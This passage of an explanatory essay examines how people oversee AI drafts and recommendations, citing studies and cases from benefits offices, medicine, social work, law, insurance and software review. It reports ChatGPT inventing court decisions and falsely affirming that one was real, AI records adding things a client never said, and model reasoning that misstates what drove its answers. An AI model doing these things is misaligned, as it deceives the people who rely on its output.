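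She may not catch the omission, because no sentence in the draft leads to page 31. She could trace every claim and never see the hospital letter, though she might come across it by luck while looking for the reminder. To find it reliably, she has to start from the file and check whether each document matters to the decision and whether the draft mentions it.

Omissions are the hardest faults to see because they leave no gap in the prose. A reader can doubt an invented fact or a bad inference because it is on the page. The work of tracing claims depends mainly on how many the draft makes, but to find omissions the reader must search the file, which may be far longer than the draft. Relins and Birks write that the whole can mislead even when no single element is wrong.

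An experienced caseworker knows that people who miss reviews often have a reason, so she looks for one when the draft gives none. A model may also pick up things that people leave out of their own notes. Joung, Nam and colleagues, in *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, had four social workers in South Korea use an AI note-taking tool for two weeks, and the participants reported that it picked up information they had missed in interviews with clients. The reviewer still has reason to compare the draft with the file, even if her own summary would have been less complete.

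### Doctors, social workers and a lawyer

Physicians in the United States increasingly answer patients' online messages by reviewing a draft written by a language model. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI draft. Four of the drafts contained errors, and on average the physicians missed two thirds of these. Only one physician addressed the errors in all four.

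Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in the drafts: a typo in a medication's name, out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, mistaken for a stomach bug. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited.

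For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians left the error in, according to epocrates, but the Medical Economics percentages imply that only seven to nine sent the draft unedited. So at least four physicians per draft, and possibly as many as eight, changed something and still left the error in. They may have been improving the medical content elsewhere in the message rather than only polishing the wording, but an edit is still poor evidence that the physician checked the draft.

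The study doesn't support the idea that omissions are harder to catch than other errors. The range of 13 to 15 is too narrow to distinguish one kind of error from another, and at least 13 physicians missed the misspelt medication, which was on the screen. The case for omissions being hardest rests on the structure of the task, as in Ms Hale's file, and a study with only four errors couldn't have tested it properly. These figures also don't show whether the physicians would have given safer advice by writing the replies themselves. But 75% of them said afterwards that the drafts were safe to use, so most had little idea of the errors they had missed.

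Drafts for real patients also leave things out. Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI replies with what physicians would write, using 146,000 conversations between more than 10,000 patients and their doctors. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the drafts were often too long, contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, and skipped follow-up questions. A physician can delete an irrelevant detail when she reads it, but she can more easily overlook a missing question, because a draft may answer everything the patient asked without asking how long the pain has lasted.

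Social workers who use tools that record a meeting and draft the official record face a slightly different task, because they were usually in the room and can check the draft against their memory. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI on society, carried out 39 interviews about these tools, mostly with social workers. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes one who found and removed a reference to suicidal ideation that her client had never mentioned. Another described records that had gone onto a child's file with the wrong names or a passage about somebody's cat.

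A quick read ought to catch the cat and the wrong names, so the reviewer in those cases had probably not read the record properly. The suicidal ideation is more worrying because it was the sort of thing that belongs in a care record, and a colleague who hadn't been at the meeting would have had no reason to question it. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, adds a kind of error that even someone who was there may miss. If a tool's summaries have a slight but persistent gender bias, each one may look acceptable by itself.

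In *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a CELCIS webinar transcript, the institute's researcher Oliver Bruff reports that some interviewees checked drafts line by line and so saved no time, while others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors. None said that errors were getting into their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records. The researchers may have happened to interview the careful ones, but it is at least as likely that people who look for glaring errors and find none conclude that the draft has no errors at all. They don't learn about an error they missed unless somebody else notices it.

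In the same interviews, one social worker called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it. Dehumanising language is a real fault in a record that a child may read years later, so correcting it matters. But correcting language feels like a thorough review, and it may leave the reviewer with less time to check whether the events in the record happened.

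The best-known failure of this kind in law is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a federal court in New York. A passenger had sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, did his research with ChatGPT, which supplied court decisions that didn't exist, with plausible names and citations. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca told the judge that he had read it for flow and large grammatical errors, but he had not looked up the decisions. The airline's lawyers tried to find them and couldn't.

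Before chatbots, LoDuca's reading would have been careless but not absurd. Very few lawyers would make up a decision with a court, a date and a page number, so a full citation was good evidence that somebody had found the case. ChatGPT can generate a full citation for a case that doesn't exist. Schwartz had even asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real and accepted its answer of yes, which gave him more fluent text from the same source but no new evidence.

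### When a recommendation comes with reasons

One possible remedy is to have the system give reasons for its recommendation, so that the reviewer has more than a verdict to examine. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in the Harvard Business School paper *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, tested this in a real competition for early-stage health innovations. They had 228 evaluators decide which submissions should go forward. Some worked without AI, some saw an AI recommendation to pass or fail the submission, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

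In Lane and colleagues' study, evaluators agreed with the AI more often when it gave a rationale. That alone isn't a fault, since good reasons ought to persuade people. But when compared with in-depth expert assessments, their decisions were no better than those of evaluators who saw only a verdict, so the rationales don't seem to have helped them tell good recommendations from bad ones. Both groups did better than the group without AI, so the recommendations themselves were useful.

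Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) found something similar in medicine. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, sometimes unaided and sometimes with a recommendation accompanied by one of several kinds of explanation. The researchers judged the choices against a consensus of expert psychopharmacologists. The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices overall. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a brief, easily understood explanation, the clinicians made significantly worse choices than they did unaided.

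This fits the fluency account well, but a significant drop with one format and no significant drop with another doesn't establish that the first format is worse. The results more firmly show that explanations did not protect the clinicians from wrong recommendations.

Relins and Birks raise another objection to explanations from language models, citing Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that a model's step-by-step reasoning often fails to reflect the factors that determined its answer. The model generates the justification in the same way as the rest of its output, so the justification may be just as wrong. An officer who finds nothing to object to in the reasons given for a risk assessment may therefore not have examined its real basis.

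For a reviewer, though, an explanation can be useful without accurately describing what happened inside the model. In the claim with the late wages, the screen showed only the man's income and the limit. Suppose it had shown this instead: "Wages counted for March: 1,500 (page 3) and 400 (page 3). Rule applied: wages count in the month of payment." The caseworker knows that wages count in the month the claimant earned them, so she could have spotted the mistake before opening the file, even if the software hadn't actually reached its answer that way. The longer explanation is less pleasant to read, but it contains specific claims that she can test.

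Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) studied when this works in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants had to find the right exit from a maze, and an AI system suggested one. An explanation could be a highlighted route to that exit. With easy mazes, the explanations made little difference to how often people accepted wrong answers, since solving the maze was not much harder than checking the route. With hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had an explanation, because following the highlighted route was still quick while solving the maze was laborious.

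Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret this as people weighing effort against benefits. People can do the task themselves, check the explanation, or accept the answer unexamined, and they will check more often when checking takes little effort compared with the alternatives. On this view, overreliance is partly a choice about effort, and a designer can change it.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, conclude more generally that an explanation helps someone decide well only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. Most explanations don't do this. A chart may accurately show that income was the most important factor in refusing the late-wages claim, but the caseworker still wouldn't know whether the software had the right income. They also point out that for many tasks no explanation could make verification easy, because the available information isn't enough to determine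 the answer.

### Does checking mean doing the work again?

Relins and Birks think this is normal with general-purpose AI, meaning systems built on language models that attempt whatever task a user describes. They contrast it with narrow tools, such as one that scores the likelihood of reoffending. An officer using that tool adds information it lacks and decides whether the score makes sense in context. She isn't supposed to check its calculations, so her task is different from the tool's.

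A language model that synthesises documents does the police officer's own job. Relins and Birks argue that an officer reviewing its analysis can find an error only if she already knows the correct analysis or works it out independently. In the first case she didn't need the system, and in the second she repeats the work it was supposed to save. They conclude that a police force can't have both the savings from automating analysis and the safety of human judgement over it, and they call the combination incoherent.

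The weak step is the claim that finding an error requires the whole correct analysis. Okoro found that J. Hale might not be a partner by looking at one bank statement, and she didn't need to know who J. Hale was. The airline's lawyers exposed the invented decisions without redoing Schwartz's legal research. Some answers are far cheaper to verify than to produce, while others cost about the same either way:

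| Answer | Work to produce it | Work to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| 8,633 is 89 × 97 | Try one possible factor after another | Do one multiplication |
| This court decision supports the client | Search the case law | Look up one decision and read it |
| A payslip on page 11 dates the 400 to January | Read the file until it turns up | Open page 11 |
| Nothing in the file explains the missed review | Read the whole file | Read the whole file |
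| This witness is believable | Weigh her account against everything else | Weigh her account against everything else |

The first three answers point to something that exists, so the reviewer only has to look at it. The fourth is a claim that something doesn't exist, which no single page can establish. The fifth is a judgement on all the evidence together. Every summary involves a claim like the fourth, usually unstated, because a reader assumes that the summary includes whatever matters. Relins and Birks are therefore largely right about completeness and emphasis, and largely wrong about individual facts. A reviewer can easily verify the individual facts in a police summary, but checking its completeness and emphasis takes considerable effort.

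Someone who already knows the correct analysis can still benefit from having a machine write it down. A social worker who has just spent an hour with a family knows what they talked about, and the tool saves her the typing. In the same webinar, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, compares the tool to a Dictaphone with a typist built in. He reports savings of up to nine hours a week on average in a pilot, in a service that requires staff to edit every note. Morgan chose the tool himself, and the Ada Lovelace interviewees who checked their drafts line by line saved no time. But the other interviewees' experience shows that a draft can be useful even to a reviewer who already knows what it should say. The saving is easiest to defend when the reviewer was at the meeting herself and still remembers it clearly.

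Evidence on patient messages is mixed, as one would expect if some drafts took more effort to verify than others. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to follow 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the drafts. The system also drafted replies to messages that never received one, which gave staff more to review. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that response times still improved by 7%. This modest gain counts against the idea that review must always take as long as the task, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone checked, and some of it could have come from checking less.

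*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings across real-world pilots and a near-universal need for clinicians to edit drafts before sending them. Timothy Burdick, a physician on the Dartmouth team, said in *Writing patient messages with AI*, published by Today's Hospitalist, that editing 75% of a message may take more time and energy than writing it from scratch. The Dartmouth researchers found that short drafts help because they are easier to edit. Short drafts also contain fewer claims to trace, though they may leave more out.

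Ms Hale's file shows how the sums might work. Suppose that reading all 40 pages takes Okoro 30 minutes and writing a summary takes another 15. Tracing each claim in the AI draft takes 10 minutes, while reading the whole file with the draft beside her takes 30:

| What Okoro does | Minutes | Faults she can expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the summary herself | 45 | No draft to check |
| Reads the whole file against the draft | 30 | Invention, inference and omission |
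| Traces the draft's claims | 10 | Invention and inference |
| Edits the wording | 3 | None of the three |

A full check takes less time than writing the summary, but it repeats the reading, which was most of the work, and saves only 15 minutes. Better page references would speed up tracing but not the search for whatever the draft left out. If the office bought the system expecting to save 35 minutes on every claim, it has left Okoro no time to find the hospital letter.

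## Workload, targets and the cost of disagreeing

Okoro needs half an hour to read a whole file against a draft, and an office that bought software to save time is unlikely to give her that long. Suppose a caseworker receives 400 recommendations in a seven-hour day, which leaves 63 seconds for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check 42, about one in ten, and has no time left for the other 358.

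She still has to click something for the claims she doesn't check. If she confirms each of them in four seconds, she can check 39 claims and confirm the other 361 unread. When 5% of recommendations are wrong, as in the office where Marsh and Okoro work, 20 of the day's 400 are wrong, and 39 claims picked at random will include about two of them. Roughly 18 wrong decisions go out that day, however conscientious she is. Checking all 400 would take 4,000 minutes, a full day's work for nearly ten caseworkers.

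She could do better if she knew which claims needed the ten minutes. Some claims take longer to verify than others. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of a reviewer who can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving but needs longer to judge whether it shows a traffic offence. An office that allows 63 seconds for every claim ignores this difference. But the claims that need more time are hard to identify. The claim with the late wages looked routine on the screen, and only the payslip on page 11 showed otherwise.

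### Cigna's claims reviews

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors reviewing claims for Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total. Spending ten minutes on each of those claims would have taken about 50,000 hours.

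Cigna called the system PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. An algorithm checked whether the test or treatment on each claim was on Cigna's list of those it accepted for the diagnosis. If it wasn't, the claim could go to one of the company's doctors, called medical directors, who signed denials in batches. Former employees said the directors saw no patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said 50 denials took ten seconds.

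Each month the directors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases. One director denied 121,000 claims in two months. If she had spent 40 seven-hour days on nothing else, she would have had about eight seconds for each.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The company said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they happened after treatment. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

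Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, defended it differently. He said that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx claims, that the list identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that reading every file would mean hiring many more medical directors.

Muney has a point that if the list is sound and the claim carries the right codes, a doctor may have little to add. The 1.2 seconds suggests that the doctor's signature carried no information about whether the denials were right, though it doesn't show that they were wrong. More time alone wouldn't have changed this, because the process didn't give the directors the patient's file.

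Reading the patient's file could change the decision. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test wasn't medically necessary, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer overturned the refusal after reading only the medical record, which the first review had skipped. ProPublica chose a striking case, and one case can't establish an error rate.

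Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the suit proceed but dismissed the claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits to six named plaintiffs (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*, 2025). The plaintiffs could amend those claims. He also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

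By late August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they proposed that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October to represent a wider class of patients. The court's existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027, so the plaintiffs have not yet had to prove at trial that Cigna's doctors examined nothing. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

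### When output grows faster than the number of reviewers

Cigna's process apparently left the file out from the start. In other workplaces, people review carefully until they have too much work to keep doing so. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents this at a mid-sized software company. Programmers there submit code changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before they are merged into the product. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

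The company reached its target in the tenth month. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of pull requests, going by the company's own labels. The total number was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The reviews changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
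| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Although the share in the second row fell to 21%, the number of commented reviews rose by about two thirds, because there were 3.1 times as many pull requests. The number of reviewers rose by about half. The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give, and to have approved most of the extra work without it.

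A missing comment is weak evidence of a missing check, since a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to say. The quality figures don't show obvious damage either. The share of changes that programmers later reversed stayed flat. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same code repository than to open a new feature there, though this is only a rough sign of whether the change needed fixing. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss many defects and give little information about how easy the code will be to maintain. The automated reviewers may also have caught errors that people would otherwise have caught. The study covered one company with generous budgets for AI tools, so the size of the shift may not be the same elsewhere.

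Reviewers didn't give AI-written changes less scrutiny than others. He and colleagues compared changes by the same programmer in the same month, allowing for size, and found that AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code, though He and colleagues found no such difference. If each AI-written change takes more work to review, a reviewer's workload has grown by more than the number of changes has.

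The company measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which showed the extra output but not that people were examining less of it. A benefits office that counts decisions per day would have the same problem.

### A model of the reviewer's choice

Lack of time can't explain every wrong approval. A caseworker who has found the payslip and is fairly sure that the refusal is wrong still has to decide whether to click "change", and her choice has consequences for her as well as for the claimant. A simple model sets out those consequences using four quantities:

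- p is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, as she sees it.
- A is what it costs her personally to accept a wrong recommendation.
- O is what it costs her to override a right one.
- e is the extra effort of overriding, compared with accepting.

If she accepts, she pays A only when the recommendation is wrong, so her expected cost is pA. If she overrides, she pays O when the recommendation was right, and she pays e in any case, so her expected cost is (1 − p)O + e. She overrides only if

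pA > (1 − p)O + e,

which is the same as

p > (O + e) / (A + O).

Suppose first that her loss from either mistake is 1 and that overriding takes no extra effort. The threshold is 1/2, so she overrides whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. Now suppose that her loss from overriding a right recommendation rises to 4 and that the extra effort adds a loss of 0.5. The threshold becomes 4.5/5, or 0.9, so a caseworker who is 80% sure that the man qualifies for housing support will still confirm the recommendation to refuse him.

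If e is at least as large as A, the threshold reaches 1 and she never overrides, even when she is certain. This is one way someone can distrust a recommendation and still accept it, as the nurses in the pilot study may have done. But the nurses had no manager and gained points for being right, so their case also needs another explanation.

The model so far takes p as given, but she can become 90% sure that a refusal is wrong only by checking it, and checking has its own cost, c. Suppose that 5% of recommendations are wrong and that a check always settles the matter. If she doesn't check, she accepts, at an expected cost of 0.05A. If she does check, she pays c every time, and in the 5% of cases where she finds a mistake she pays e to correct it instead of A. Checking is worth her while only if

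c < 0.05(A − e).

If accepting a wrong recommendation is as bad for her as an extra hour's work, and an override takes half an hour, a check is worthwhile only if it takes less than 90 seconds. Even if overriding took no time, the limit would be three minutes, and a proper check takes ten.

Few caseworkers calculate like this, and most care about the people whose claims they handle. The model can include that concern in A, which is higher for a caseworker who would lie awake over a wrongful refusal. It counts the claimant's loss only as far as the caseworker cares about it, so it shows how a decent person can approve decisions that are bad for claimants. The model's numbers are invented, and the cases below can only suggest whether a rule raises or lowers each one.

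### How workplace rules move the threshold

Several ordinary rules raise the threshold without forbidding anyone to disagree:

| Rule or circumstance | A | O | e | She overrides if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs, no extra effort | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Written reasons for overrides only | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Managers blame her for mistaken overrides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Both of these rules | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
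| Both, and half of wrong acceptances never come to light | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.00 (never) |

An office that asks for written reasons only when someone overrides a recommendation makes disagreeing take more effort. *Between the Algorithm's Recommendation and the Individual's Will*, an article on personal autonomy, warns that shifting the burden of justification in this way can make departing from a recommendation "institutionally costly". Written reasons leave a record and may discourage a caseworker from overriding out of prejudice, but the rule does not require an explanation from a caseworker who accepts a recommendation out of prejudice.

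Requiring reasons whether she accepts or rejects the recommendation would bring e back towards zero, because the writing would take equally long either way, but she wouldn't have time to do it for 400 claims a day. One minute of writing per claim would use 400 of her 420 minutes, leaving three seconds to examine each claim. Asking for reasons on only a random sample of acceptances would take less time, though accepting would still usually be quicker than rejecting.

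Throughput targets also raise e. In an office without a target, spending six minutes explaining an override is a small nuisance. When the caseworker has to clear 400 claims a day, those six minutes are the time allowed for nearly six other claims, and she falls behind. Time spent checking also comes out of the time for other claims, so a target makes her less likely both to find a mistake and to correct it.

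Managers who question overrides may raise O or e, depending on when they do it. If they criticise her only when an override turns out to be mistaken, they raise O, and she can avoid criticism by being right. If they call her in over every override, they raise e, because she has to explain herself even when she was right. The second practice is worse for claimants, since it can stop her from overriding even when she is certain the recommendation is wrong.

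A depends largely on whether anyone discovers the error. Cigna estimated in one corporate document that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx denial. If a reviewer in such a system faced a penalty of 1 for a wrong denial, but only when the patient appealed, the expected value of A would be 0.05. With O at 1 and no extra effort, she would have to be more than 95% sure that a denial was wrong before overriding it.

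When the software recommends refusing a claim, wrongly accepting the recommendation harms a claimant who may never complain, while wrongly overriding it pays public money to someone who doesn't qualify, which an auditor may notice. The consequences are reversed when the software recommends a grant, so a caseworker worried about auditors will find it easier to override grants than refusals.

### Job centres in Poland

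Poland's job centres are close to a real example of several of these burdens occurring together. In 2014 the government introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, using 24 pieces of information about each person. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. The third profile, which covered about 30% of the unemployed, offered very little in practice. Clerks could accept or refuse the profile the software assigned.

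AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics showing that they refused it in just under 1 in 100 cases. The main reason was that they had too little time to think each case through, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors if anyone challenged the decision later. The shortage of time raises c and e in the model, and the fear of repercussions raises O. The EDPS notes that in some places, local managers who feared scrutiny from above discouraged or prohibited overriding.

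Staff evidently didn't think the software was nearly always right, so an override rate below 1% is hard to interpret as general agreement. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% said that it should change. These are opinions about the system rather than individual cases, so we can't use them to estimate how many profiles were wrong.

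The clerks may also have disagreed in ways that the statistics didn't capture. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks who were critical of the algorithm hesitated to overrule it. They found pressures from policy and management, and also clerks who worked around the system without openly correcting it.

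In the interview that fed the software, clerks had to match a person's open answer, for instance about the main obstacle to finding work, to one of 22 options. A clerk who expected an unhelpful profile could in principle pick a different option and then accept the result. She would avoid the extra effort of an override and leave no disagreement for a supervisor to question. The person might get better help, but the office would record one more correct recommendation, and nobody would learn that the software needed fixing.

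Practice also varied between offices using the same software. In many areas the computer in effect made the decision, while in others its profile was one part of a wider assessment. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on clerks' oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The variation suggests that managers can change how people use a system without replacing it. The government abolished the profiling in 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data it used.

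### Targets for volume and for agreement

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income people had reported to the welfare agency and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without a proper review, influenced by targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. These employees had the power to override the system and understood it well enough to do so, at least in theory, but managers rewarded them for volume rather than for using that power.

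Employers can also set targets for how closely staff follow the recommendation. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, described one at naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that managed care after hospital stays for people with private Medicare plans. Its software predicted how long each patient would need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. According to internal documents and former employees, managers told staff to keep actual stays within 3% of the prediction, and later narrowed this to 1%.

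UnitedHealth replied that it did not use the software to make coverage decisions. It described the prediction as a guide to the care a patient might need, and said that coverage followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

For a patient with a predicted stay of 17 days, 3% is about half a day and 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, an employee who approved a single extra day would miss it. If it applied to the average across her caseload, she could approve an extra week for one patient only if she approved shorter stays for others. Either way, disagreeing would count against her even when she was right, so the target has the same effect as a large e.

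This could have happened even if UnitedHealth's reply is true. A company can truthfully call a prediction a guide and leave the formal decision to someone else, while the employees who use the prediction still have strong reasons to follow it. Comparing actual lengths of stay with the predicted ones would show whether employees departed from the predictions, and their appraisals would show whether doing so affected how they were rated.

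### Whose mistake counts

The reviewer and her employer may disagree about what counts as a wrong recommendation. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran an experiment on discrimination with 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

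Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. A third of the professionals chose unaided. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that took account of gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, and the rest received them from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

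The professionals followed the generic AI and the fair AI equally often, so their oversight didn't prevent the generic AI's discrimination, even though they knew about it. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. This complicates any plan to improve decisions just by making overrides easier, since that also helps reviewers who want to discriminate.

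The pay rules may partly explain the result. Participants earned more if the applicant they hired got more sums right, or if the borrower they chose paid back more, and they earned nothing for being fair. Accepting a discriminatory recommendation therefore lost them money only if it also picked the weaker applicant. The experiment didn't vary the pay rules, so it can't show how much they mattered. The amounts were also small, averaging 6.0 euros for the human resources professionals and 4.4 euros for the bankers.

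The EU Policy Lab (2025), in the Commission's summary, adds that professionals often put their company's interests before fairness. That finding comes from interviews and workshops with 13 of the 1,411 participants, who volunteered. It shows how some experienced people describe their choices, but not how common the attitude is. The same volunteers asked for clearer guidance on when to override. An employer who gave it would lower O, because a caseworker who can point to a rule has less to fear if her override is mistaken.

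### Radiologists in front of a jury

Some of the consequences of disagreeing come from outside the workplace. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a fictional malpractice case in which a patient was suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and, if so, what it had found.

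When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, 50% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 73% when the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had rejected the warning. For lung cancer, the figures were 64% and 79%. The patient suffered the same harm in each version, so participants were reacting to the disagreement. Fewer sided with the patient when they also learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

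How much reason a radiologist has to agree with the AI depends on what it recommends. Suppose it flags a bleed. If she wrongly rejects the warning, she is in the position that produced the 73% figure. If she wrongly accepts it, she orders a scan the patient didn't need, which is much less likely to end in court. O is high and A is low, so she has good reason to accept the alarm even if she doubts it. If the AI finds nothing and she wrongly accepts that, she may still lose the lawsuit, and agreeing with the AI gave no significant protection compared with not having used it. If she wrongly overrides it, she orders an unnecessary scan. A is now high and O is low, so she has a reason to look again.

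The study therefore suggests that radiologists are under pressure to accept alarms, which would probably lead to unnecessary tests, but not to accept every recommendation. The percentages are a poor guide to actual verdicts, because real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate with each other, and many claims settle before trial. But a radiologist who has heard about the percentages may still find it harder to reject a warning she believes is false.

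## Accountability without understanding

A jury can blame the radiologist because the decision was hers. Whether the blame is fair depends on two conditions that philosophers since Aristotle have placed on responsibility. The control condition requires that her action was up to her, and the knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what she was doing. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, while a nurse who injects the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle has control but lacks knowledge.

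A reviewer can have formal authority over a decision but lack the information to judge it or the freedom to act on that judgment. A naviHealth employee might have known that a patient needed another week in a nursing home, but if the internal documents and former employees are right, the extra week would have counted against her target. Cigna's medical directors could in principle have refused to sign a denial, but former employees said that the directors saw no patient records, so they would have had nothing to base a refusal on.

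Ignorance excuses people only when it isn't their own fault. Peter LoDuca, who signed the filing in *Mata v. Avianca*, didn't know that ChatGPT had invented the court decisions, but he could have checked them, and it was his job to. The Cigna directors are a harder case. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds can't know whether any of them is right, but she knows that she hasn't looked. It would be odd to blame her for misjudging a blood test she never assessed, but a patient could fairly blame her for signing as though she had. If the former employees' account is accurate, Cigna deserves more of the blame, because it decided what the directors would see.

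### Three Mile Island and the moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people often blame whoever was nearest, even if that person had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, blaming the human operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. In her account it went like this:

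1. A pipe had been clogging for weeks, and the plant's managers chose not to shut down the reactor to deal with it.
2. Two days before the accident, a worker tested some valves in the backup cooling system and left them closed by mistake. Nothing in the control room showed their position.
3. At 4 am on 28 March, two maintenance workers trying to clear the pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down, as its designers intended.
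4. The backup system started, but the closed valves blocked its water. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed open, so that cooling water drained away.
5. The operators had no direct reading of the water level. They inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full, and concluded that there was too much water. They switched off the remaining backup pumps.
6. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its core melted.

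The operators could switch off the pumps, but they couldn't see how much water there was. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been minor except for human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error, although humans also designed the control room and postponed the repairs.

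Rules can produce the same result before anything goes wrong. Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Under the certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does so and the plane still crashes, the failure can only be the pilot's. A benefits office does something similar when it classifies its software as advisory. A wrong recommendation becomes a wrong decision only when a caseworker approves it, so every wrong decision is recorded as a caseworker's.

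Elish writes about blame in the press and public opinion rather than legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technician also had no sign of a problem except patients' reports of pain. This suggests that operators attract blame when they appear to have had a chance to step in, and a reviewer with a "change" button always appears to have had that chance.

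### Quasi-automation at the border

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) uses "quasi-automation" for a system that is fully automated except that a human rubber-stamps the result. One of his examples is software that helps police decide which air passengers to search.

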